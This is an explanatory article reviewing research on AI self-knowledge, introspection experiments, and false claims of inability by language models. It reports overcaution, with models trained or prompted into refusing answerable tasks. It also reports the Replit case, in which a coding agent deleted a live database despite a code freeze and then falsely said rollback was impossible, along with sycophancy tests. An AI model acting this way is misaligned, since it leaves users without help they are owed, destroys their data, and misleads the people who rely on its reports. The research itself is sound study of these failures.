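Most of the models in the forecasting experiments ranked tasks better than chance, but an outsider might have ranked them just as well. Some coding problems are too hard for nearly every model, so anyone who can recognise them can predict many of a model's failures without knowing anything about that model.

Researchers therefore distinguish an accurate self-report from privileged self-knowledge, which is knowledge a model has of itself that an outsider with the same information would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. A person knows whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, but others have to infer it from what the person does or says.

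A model can correctly report a weakness without any privileged self-knowledge. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) discusses the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If a model received a lot of negative feedback on such problems during training, another model could reach the same conclusion from that feedback. Without such feedback, the statement might come from introspection. The statement would have been true of GPT-4 when it did not write out its steps, but GPT-4 could have learned it from what people had written about language models.

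The usual test is to give an outsider the same information as the model and see which does better. Comșa and Shanahan found that a model could correctly judge its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested four models on that judgment, using their own sentences and one another's, and gave them only the prompt and the sentence. The models did no better with their own sentences. Their answers followed the style of the sentence instead of the actual setting, so they were judging the text as any reader might.

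### Self-descriptions that fit any AI assistant

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied the same idea to how models behave across many situations. They tested six small or medium-sized models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, making twelve entries from six developers. Their nine evaluations included tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure, choosing wrong answers to gain points, and knowledge of academic subjects.

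Each evaluation has several conditions. In the one on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, each condition is an academic subject. The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user disagreed. Separately, they asked the model to predict how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in such situations. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means they don't follow it at all.

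Blandfort and Pawar used three comparisons to test whether a model's predictions were about itself in particular. They asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". They averaged the other models' predictions about themselves and checked how well the average fitted the model in question. They also averaged the other models' measured behaviour, which involves no self-report.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation, all nine evaluations | Correlation, academic knowledge only |
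|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models, about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

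When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Seeing the exact test questions helped, but their answers predicted their own behavior just as well when the question was about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did.

The comparison with other models' answers somewhat favours the outsiders, because an average of several predictions is usually more accurate than a single one. A fairer comparison checks each model's predictions separately against its own behaviour and that of every other model. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the others', so the models were in effect describing AI assistants in general.

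A model's track record helped other models predict its behavior as much as it helped the model itself. When Blandfort and Pawar showed each model its measured rates under other conditions, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records. Claude may be better at reading such records, so the researchers also had six models read one another's. The correlation was 0.25 when the models predicted one another and 0.24 when they predicted themselves.

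The leading models were no better at plain self-report than the smaller ones, although the uncertainty is too large to rule out a modest improvement.

Asking about "you" did change the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This flattering bias about harmful behaviour does not imply that models also exaggerate their abilities. On academic knowledge, they rated themselves slightly above AI agents in general, but 8 points below their actual accuracy. When they saw the questions, they overestimated their accuracy by 7 points.

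### Subjects that most models find hard

Blandfort and Pawar's academic evaluation, which they call Capability, is the most relevant to claims of inability. It uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They measured each model's accuracy on 20 questions per subject and based the final results on 23 subjects they had set aside.

A model could barely tell from a description alone which subjects it would do well in, but the average accuracy of the other models predicted its results very well. Other models' scores would have been a better guide to GPT-5.5's weak subjects than GPT-5.5's own answer.

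This doesn't show that models are ignorant of their peculiar strengths, because in this evaluation they had hardly any. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's results is specific to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. On Capability the share was only about 4%. The rest came from subjects that nearly every model finds easy or nearly every model finds hard. A model that knew its own strengths perfectly would have scored only slightly higher than the average of the others. The share was much higher on some other evaluations, including about 97% on a test of whether a model acting as an airline's agent breaks the company's rules.

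Predicting accuracy also requires more than self-knowledge, because a model might correctly predict which answer it will give but fail to predict that the answer is wrong. For this reason, Blandfort and Pawar do not treat Capability as a pure test of self-knowledge.

Asking a model about "AI agents in general" may not give a perfect outsider's prediction either. In a preliminary test, six models predicted how a named model would do on the exact MMLU questions. Their predictions correlated more with their own results (0.28) than with the named model's (0.21). Apparently, a model reading a question processes it much as it would when answering, and this affects its prediction whichever model the prediction is about. If so, some information about a model's own ability does enter its forecasts, though the model does not use it selectively when predicting its own performance. In the final results,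 predictions on Capability fitted the model's own accuracy (0.43) only slightly better than other models' (0.40).

Numeral scripts could make a better test, because models differ more in which ones they can read. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, for example, had opposite scores for converting Burmese numbers. An outsider who knew only how models generally perform would make the same prediction for both. Researchers could ask each model whether it can convert Burmese numbers, and ask other models the same question about these two. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were each right about themselves and the other models were wrong, that would be evidence of privileged self-knowledge about an ability. The test would need scripts for which nobody had published results before the models were trained, since otherwise the models could have learned the answers from their training data.

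### What happened when models trained on their own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about themselves by fine-tuning them (training them further on a narrow set of examples). Each example showed a few yes-or-no questions of one kind and asked, "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" The correct reply was the rate of Yes answers the researchers had measured for that model, such as 83.

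The four models they trained this way learned to predict themselves better, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. Using kinds of question left out of the training, the researchers measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" regardless of content. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions of this tendency correlated more closely with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). A second round of training on the new behaviour could correct the predictions, but might also change the behaviour again. Gemma 4 31B's behaviour barely changed, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour equally well.

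The improvement was also narrow. Training on yes-or-no questions did not consistently help the models predict their accuracy in different subjects, or how often they would give in to a user who disagreed.

### Models that predicted themselves better than an outsider did

Binder and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge. They asked models about short replies they had not yet given. For example, they asked whether a model's answer would be even or odd if it were told to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6. The model had to respond at once, without first writing out the reply itself.

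The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's. They then tested both on kinds of task that were not in the training data. Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own replies correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. The advantage therefore can't be due to one model being stronger. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

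A second experiment tested whether the models had merely memorised facts about themselves. Binder and colleagues changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Its predictions about itself still matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%). A model relying on memorised facts should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

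Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its own reply. If asked what the second letter of its reply would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount", the model might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u" before writing anything.

Such a simulation could cover only short replies, and the models did fail to predict longer ones. They could not predict how long a reply would be, or whether a film review they wrote would be positive, better than by always guessing the most common result. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

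This limits how far self-simulation could help with numerals. A model might be able to work out silently what it would answer if asked to convert a single Thai digit, but the product of two three-digit numbers, written in Thai digits, is probably too long to simulate. Even a successful simulation would only predict the model's answer. Whether that answer is correct depends on a fact outside the model, as Binder and colleagues point out.

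Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on newer models and got similar gains. Llama 3.3 70B went from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting properties of its next reply. But its predictions of how it behaves across many situations hardly improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest, though nobody has tested this yet, that a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt already contains information about its next reply, which training can teach it to report. Its activity at any one moment would not contain its success rate over hundreds of different questions, so there would be nothing comparable to report.

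### Replies to the self-prediction experiments

One objection is that a model may predict itself better than an outsider does without introspecting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in two models' training data and in how they learn could produce the same advantage. The paper tested models that had not been specially trained to predict themselves. Their stated judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than other models' probabilities.

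Later tests have given conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Both improved considerably, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. These are small models, and Binder and colleagues also found almost no advantage for self-prediction in GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested.

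*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives evidence that a model does know more about itself than an outsider does. A model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behavior in other cases than an explanation by a model from a different family, even when that model was stronger. Reasoning models may have benefited from seeing their own chain of thought, which the outsiders could not see, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not write one.

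Predicting which of its answers will be correct is a more direct test of whether a model knows its own abilities. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which MMLU questions they and the other model would get right. When the predicting model could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, because Qwen more often knew the right answer. The study then hid the answers to remove this advantage, and still found little sign that a model had special knowledge of its own results.

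*Masked by Consensus* (2026) argues that such negative results may be premature. Models often get the same questions right and wrong, so an outside model can predict another's success from its own. Privileged self-knowledge would therefore show mainly on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The same problem arises on Capability, where the model-specific share is so small that an outsider already predicts almost everything that can be predicted.

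### Detecting a concept planted in the model

Talking with a model is not enough to establish whether it introspects, because its training data includes many human descriptions of introspection that it can imitate. Philosophers and psychologists disagree even about human introspection, which some link closely to consciousness and others consider an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

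*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) avoided this problem by changing Claude's internal activity and testing whether Claude could detect the change. To find a pattern associated with a particular word, Lindsey recorded Claude's activity after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey added this pattern to Claude's activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about, using a prompt that contained no clue to the word. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported the injection before the word appeared in its reply and then identified the concept.

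Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the pattern was injected at the best strength and location. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it more likely to agree.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation, then asked about that word rather than about injected thoughts. Claude called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into Claude's internal activity before that point, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its account of what it had meant to write therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text.

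Most attempts failed, and some of the failures resembled false claims of inability. When researchers injected the pattern for "ocean", Claude replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The pattern clearly affected the reply, though Claude denied noticing it.

Training and prompting affect such denials. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and that versions trained to refuse less did better. Some of these versions also reported injections that had not happened. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), different wordings and background information raised an open model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%.

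Critics accept that models can sometimes detect an injection but disagree about what this shows. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify it, and often guess a common word instead. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that a model might report an irregularity in its processing without representing its own state at all, much as a smoke alarm responds to smoke. The same paper notes that a model trained specifically to detect injections caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms. That training may have created a new mechanism, so the result is weak evidence of what ordinary models can do.

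After a year of such experiments, Shiller (2026) called the results "fairly messy" in *LLM Introspection*. Shiller repeated earlier experiments on a wide range of models and found that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection. The strongest candidates for introspection are proprietary models, whose internal activity outsiders cannot examine. Shiller therefore argues that researchers with access to those models need to show that they are different.

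### Internal states and abilities

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Lindsey writes that failures of introspection "remain the norm" and that the mechanisms behind the successes may be shallow. Binder and colleagues claim introspection only for simple tasks and only after training. Blandfort and Pawar accept that training can teach a model to predict its next reply, and leave open whether access to internal activity could one day support broader self-descriptions.

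Researchers disagree about what explains the successes. Binder and colleagues attribute their models' advantage to internal access, but critics attribute it to ordinary differences between models. Lindsey takes Claude's reports as evidence of limited awareness of its internal states. Critics think Claude could produce those reports just by being sensitive to anything unusual. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the overall evidence for privileged access "mixed".

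Part of the conflict comes from treating different kinds of self-knowledge as one. The positive results mostly concern something present in the model at the time, such as a planted concept or the next word of a reply, whereas an ability concerns how the model would perform over many attempts. Claude could notice the concept of bread in its activity without knowing how often it multiplies Burmese numbers correctly.

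A model might also lack access to the steps it uses to do a task. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report when asked what it is thinking about, and finds that its other internal activity is less reportable. Nobody has shown which kind of activity converts unfamiliar digits. If it is the less reportable kind, Claude could read a Thai number correctly but have no internal evidence to draw on when asked whether it can.

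## Can models be trained or prompted to judge their abilities better?

A model could learn its weaknesses from its results, as an outsider would, so it doesn't need privileged self-knowledge to describe itself accurately. Training has made models' self-reports a little more accurate, but it has also made models decline far more tasks, many of which they could have done.

### Nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour

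*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* describes the broadest test of self-reports. The researchers asked models nine kinds of question about themselves, then ran the models to find the true answers.

| What the model has to give | Form of the reply |
|---|---|
| Whether a change to the prompt would change its answer | Yes or no |
| How likely a change is to alter its answer | Probability |
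| Which of three changes is most likely to alter its answer | Choice |
| Which part of the prompt affects its answer most | Choice |
| How likely it is to answer correctly | Probability |
| The confidence it reported when it answered | Probability |
| How often its replies would have some feature, such as a loop in a program | Probability |
| Its full reply to a prompt | Text |
| An edit to the prompt that would change its answer | Text |

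In one of the problems, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times that, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, which is one pound too low. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all predicted that the note would not change their answer. In ten trials each, GPT switched to 622 nine times and Gemini every time. Claude switched three times, so its prediction counted as correct.

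Raw scores on such questions can mislead. If a model's answers change in only 5% of cases, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. The researchers therefore measure "skill", which is the model's score minus the score of a simple rule that always gives the same reply, based on the model's overall record. Zero means the model did no better than the rule, and 1 is the maximum. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147.

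Even that figure is generous, because the researchers set the rule's score at zero for two kinds of question, predicting a full reply and proposing an edit, so any success on them counts as skill. Almost all the skill of the three small models with detailed results, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, came from those two kinds.

The question about answering correctly is the one that concerns ability. On it the three models scored −0.048, −0.028 and 0.012, so each would have done about as well by stating its average accuracy every time. (The rule has an advantage here, because nobody tells the model its average accuracy.)

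### What training changed

To make training examples, the researchers took questions from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four used in the test. A second language model proposed changes to each prompt, some meant to alter the first model's answer and others to keep it the same. The first model then answered both versions, and whether its answers differed determined the correct reply to "Would this change your answer?" When a change did not have the intended effect, the second model revised it or the researchers discarded it.

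They then used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded replies more likely. A reply earned up to one point for accuracy and half a point for following the required format.

| Model | Skill before | Skill after | Share of the rise in raw score due to better predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 38% |

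The rest of the rise came from better formatting. The test gives an unreadable reply the worst possible score, and before training, some models reasoned so long that they ran out of space to answer.

Without the two kinds of question where the rule scores zero, the average skill of all three trained models is almost exactly zero, which means training brought them up to the level of the simple rule but not past it. They did beat the rule at choosing which of three changes would matter most. On the question of whether they would answer correctly, Llama's skill rose to 0.026 but GPT-OSS's fell to −0.044, so there is little sign that the models learned which questions they would get right. Qwen and GPT-OSS also lost about five percentage points on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

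The researchers do not interpret the gains as privileged self-knowledge. They trained models to estimate how likely a change was to alter an answer, then had them make estimates about one another. The results conflict. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did. However, a capable model could do well on these questions just by learning how prompts generally affect language models.

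### Teaching a model to decline

People usually give a chatbot a task without first asking whether it can do it, so developers have also tried to train models to decline tasks they can't do.

An early study, *Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024), used tasks that a text-only model cannot do, such as dusting a bookshelf or booking a flight. When the prompt explained what made a task impossible and asked for a confidence score, GPT-4 separated possible from impossible tasks almost perfectly (AUROC 0.965). Without such help, GPT-4o declined only 58.5% of another set of impossible tasks. The researchers attribute this to training only on feasible tasks, where every example shows an attempt and the model learns to attempt everything.

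They tested remedies on Llama 2 7B, using a public collection of instructions and replies. To measure helpfulness, they had GPT-4o compare each version's replies with those of Meta's chat version of the model.

| Training examples | Impossible tasks declined | Ordinary tasks declined | Replies preferred to the chat version's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 13.0% | 7.0% | 55.1% |
| Refusals substituted where the task was beyond the model | 73.5% | 8.1% | 44.3% |
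| Refusals substituted at random | 14.0% | 18.4% | 29.6% |
| New impossible tasks added, with refusals | 17.5% | 6.5% | 43.2% |

The random substitutions show how training could produce false claims of inability. After training on them, the model declined more than twice as many ordinary tasks as before, but hardly any more of the impossible ones.

Choosing the right examples worked much better, and refusals of ordinary tasks rose by only about one point. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since about 7.5% of the tasks in the training data were impossible for the model. But the model's replies became less helpful in general.

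Such refusals also go out of date. The claim that a chatbot cannot draw is one example. Similarly, a model that says it cannot book a flight may be able to if it can use a web browser.

### How many right answers a refusal costs

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, devised two scores that show what a model gains and loses by learning to reply "I don't know". Both compare its replies before and after the change:

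prudence = D₁ / (D₁ + W)

over-conservativeness = D₂ / C

The original model answered C questions correctly, and the new model declines D₂ of them. Of the questions the original model did not get right, the new model declines D₁ and answers W wrongly.

The researchers tested Llama 2 Chat 13B on general-knowledge questions. The original model answered every question and got 73.7% right, or 737 right and 263 wrong in every 1,000. The last two columns apply the published scores to those numbers.

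| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Wrong answers avoided, at most | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction that permits declining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 89 | 92 |
| Training to decline questions it failed ten times out of ten | 47.7% | 9.9% | 125 | 73 |
| The same, with confidence expressed in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 155 | 79 |
| Training on all ten attempts, with a refusal in place of each wrong one | 67.7% | 15.9% | 178 | 117 |

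(The numbers of wrong answers avoided are upper limits because the new model may get some of the 263 questions right.)

With the instruction alone, at least half of the refusals were for questions the model had previously answered correctly. With the last method, about 40% were. In most of these cases "I don't know" was false, though some of the earlier answers may have been lucky guesses.

Switching from the third method to the last avoids at most 23 more wrong answers and loses 38 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.65 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Yang and colleagues nevertheless rate the last method highest, because their "honesty score" averages the two percentages without weighting them by the number of questions each covers.

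How often the model declines questions it could answer depends on how close the questions are to the limit of what it knows. On a new set of ordinary questions, the last method's over-conservativeness rose to 24.4%. The third method did much better when the questions the model could answer were clearly different from those it couldn't. With that method, the model declined 79.9% of questions about scientific papers too recent for it to know, and only 3.6% of questions it very probably could answer.

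TruthRL, a more recent method, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to decline a question, and it loses fewer right answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, about 84% of the questions the trained models declined were ones the original models had got wrong. The original models had answered the other 16% correctly.

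But an outside check did equally well. It has the model answer several times and withholds the answer if the attempts disagree in meaning. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues set it to withhold as many answers as TruthRL did, it was also right about 84–85% of the time. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall because its training had also improved its answers, but it was no better than the check at recognising which questions to decline.

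Researchers need to compare methods at the same rate of answering. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but it may not judge its abilities any better. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

### Rewards that make declining worthwhile

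Reinforcement learning usually gives a correct answer one point and anything else nothing. A refusal then earns no more than a wrong answer, so a model has no reason to decline. *Knowing When to Quit* and TruthRL both give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of success is p, an attempt earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If a refusal earns r points, the model does best to attempt the task only when 2p − 1 is greater than r, or

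p > (1 + r)/2

With r = 0, the model should attempt any task it has more than a 50% chance of solving. *Knowing When to Quit* also tested r = 0.5, which raises that threshold to 75%.

A model that learned the second rule perfectly would decline a task that it solves seven times out of ten. If it declined by saying "I can't solve this", training would have rewarded a false statement. Even if the model judged its chances perfectly, it would have only two replies to choose from, and neither means "I will probably get this right, but check it."

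*Knowing When to Quit* applied its rewards to number puzzles. Models almost never declined a puzzle unless the prompt told them to admit when they couldn't solve it, so training would have had few refusals to reward. The researchers created more refusals from failed attempts by cutting off the wrong answer, inserting an apology for being unable to solve the problem, and having the model summarise how far it had got. When Qwen3-8B did not solve a puzzle, it either declined or gave a wrong answer. Training cut the share of wrong answers in these cases from 65.5% to 7.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 78.6% to 1.0% for Qwen3-14B.

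A model that refused every puzzle would score a perfect 0% on this measure, so the score means little without the number of puzzles solved. The researchers report that performance held up. These refusals were also better founded than GPT-4's apologies about numerals, because the model had worked on the problem first.

It is unclear how precisely developers can control a model's caution through rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the balance between right and wrong answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that TruthRL's rate of answering barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards. They also cite other work in which trained models settled into a narrow, cautious range. With an outside check, the operator can change the threshold without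 retraining the model.

### Instructions to decline

Telling a model to decline when it is unsure is much cheaper than training it, but has similar drawbacks. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o from giving answers it had no evidence for, but also made it decline 10% of the questions it had the evidence to answer.

Telling models to admit when a problem is beyond them can work worst on hard problems, where it is most needed. *Knowing When to Quit* gave models this instruction for a set of puzzles, and counted a puzzle as solvable if the model got it right in more than half of its attempts. As the puzzles became harder, Qwen3-32B went from declining 100% of the unsolvable ones to declining 30%, and from declining none of the solvable ones to declining 10%. Overall, it attempted puzzles it could not solve about six times as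 often as it declined puzzles it could solve.

The same problem affects agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 possible tasks and altered versions that nobody could complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. In one test, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible tasks, but it also stopped and gave the correct reason without inventing a result in only 26.

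The researchers then searched for better instructions and control software, leaving the model unchanged. One search rewarded only correct refusals. On new customer-service tasks, the resulting agent still handled 8 of the 32 impossible tasks correctly, but it completed only 9 of the 32 possible ones, down from 19. A second search also rewarded completing possible tasks. That agent still completed 19 possible tasks, never wrongly declined one, and handled 10 of the impossible tasks correctly. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 8 and 10 means little, but the fall from 19 to 9 is large.

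Scoring refusals alone can also credit a model for refusals it didn't write. In another condition, a simple scoring rule would have given the agent credit for 53 of 64 impossible tasks, but the control software had written all of those refusals.

Tests of agents now often measure both needless refusals and failures to refuse when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does this with paired tasks. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that agents needed and found that no model was best both at completing the original tasks and at stopping when a tool was missing.

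### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

A simpler change affects how a model judges an existing answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with an answer filled in, and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's earlier message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. The researchers tested all four options for each question in both positions, so the two versions contained the same answers.

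The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated their confidence as a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points. The bias also appeared in mathematics problems and in questions without listed options.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. One would expect the opposite from a model that flatters its users, which should be more confident in the user's answer.

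The researchers' remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score. This requires no training and brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, but it did not remove the overconfidence. Only one of four options can be correct, so a model's confidence scores for them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was about 198–315% when the answers were presented as the model's own and 135–243% when they were presented as the user's.

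The remedy also seems to lower a model's confidence more than it helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones, since the bias affected both kinds of answer. Most of the overconfidence came from post-training, and the base versions of the same models were considerably better calibrated.

The remedy can't correct an apology like GPT-4's, because the apology contains no answer to assess. Whether ownership bias extends to refusals is an open question. If it does, a model that has just said it cannot read Thai numerals would be more confident in that claim than if a user had made it.

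## What should a user or tester do when a model says it cannot do something?

A false claim of inability does little harm if the user tries anyway. But in July 2025 such a claim nearly persuaded a company that it had permanently lost its data.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the programming platform Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin wrote, in posts reprinted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback worked, though Fortune describes the recovery as manual. SaaStr later wrote that the false information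 "nearly prevented data recovery".

Unlike GPT-4's apologies, which concerned its own skill, the Replit agent's claim concerned the system around it. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and neither model could have worked out which backups Replit kept from programming skill alone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, but the public ones would have been enough. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which describes a rollback as reverting "any database changes" along with the code. Reading the guide for a minute would have given Lemkin better evidence than the agent's statement did.

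By August 2025 the agent could consult the documentation (Replit, 2025). The correct answer has since become more complicated, so an agent that answers from memory could easily be wrong again. According to Replit's *Data recovery* guide, users can restore a development database to a checkpoint and a production database to a chosen moment, for which one of the paid plans keeps only seven days of history.

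A rollback that works discards every change since the checkpoint, so anyone who doubts an agent's claim about rollbacks should copy the current state before trying one.

### Four kinds of "I can't"

The right check depends on what the model says it lacks.

| What the model says it lacks | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | "I can't read Burmese numerals" | Set tasks with known answers |
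| Access | "I don't have a browser" | Look at the settings and documentation, then request an action with a visible result |
| Knowledge | "I have no information about this person" | Request facts that another source can confirm |
| Permission | "I can't help with that" | Read the rules that the developer or operator has published |

The Replit claim belongs with access, since it concerned what the platform could do.

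The same "I can't" may have different causes. If a chatbot says it can't read a scanned letter, the file may never have reached the model, or the model may have received it but failed to make out the handwriting. A user can tell these apart by uploading a plain text file that contains a random number and asking for the number. If the model gives the right number, uploads work and the problem is with the letter.

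Lack of permission is the only kind of "cannot" that repeated attempts can't settle. A model may refuse under one wording and comply under another, but that shows only that it applies a rule unevenly. Models sometimes phrase a rule as an inability, so a user may want to ask which it is, although the reply will be another self-report.

### Denials by more recent models

The best evidence that newer models deny abilities they have comes from an experiment that gave them tools they did not need. For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions in ten fields, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" They gave each question to six models twice, once with no tool and once with a tool from the same field that could not answer it. For a general question about weather, for example, the tool looked up current conditions in a named place.

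The third column shows the results after Paturi and colleagues added a short instruction to the system prompt, telling the model that tools are optional and do not limit what it may answer from its own knowledge.

| Model | Correct with no tool | Correct with an unneeded tool | Correct with the tool and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 93.8% |
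| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 83.6% |

Flash-Lite could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool. When it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It could evidently answer the question, so its claim of inability was false.

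Some of the other lost answers had a different cause. Llama called the useless tool in 76% of trials, and many of its failures probably came from forcing the question into a lookup. Flash-Lite called it in only 39 of 500 trials but failed in 383, so at least 344 of its failures happened without a call. Paturi and colleagues counted correct answers, not denials, so their results don't show how many of these replies stated an inability. They also ran each question only once per condition, and none of the six models was among the strongest when the paper appeared. Still, the comparison with no tool checked that the model could answer the same question moments earlier, and the numeral experiments on GPT-4 had no such check.

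The instruction raised the average from 63.5% to 88.0%, but it also made GPT-OSS less likely to use a tool when a task required one (72.4% of the time, down from 94.4%). For an ordinary user, the easiest remedy is to switch the tools off and ask again.

Complaints from users are much harder to interpret, because the user can't see what the model received. In January 2026 several people reported that Claude Opus 4.5 denied having a browser in the code editor Cursor. One had used the browser through the same model for two weeks. But in the forum thread, *Why is opus 4.5 telling me it does not have the ability*, Cursor's staff pointed to a known fault in recent versions of the editor, so the model's denial may well have been true. A second user asked Claude whether it could use the browser, and it replied that it could. When the user told it to go to example.com, it said the browser's functions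 were missing from its list, so the confident "yes" was probably the error. Asking Claude to visit a page was a better test than asking whether it could use the browser, because the visit could only succeed if the tool was there.

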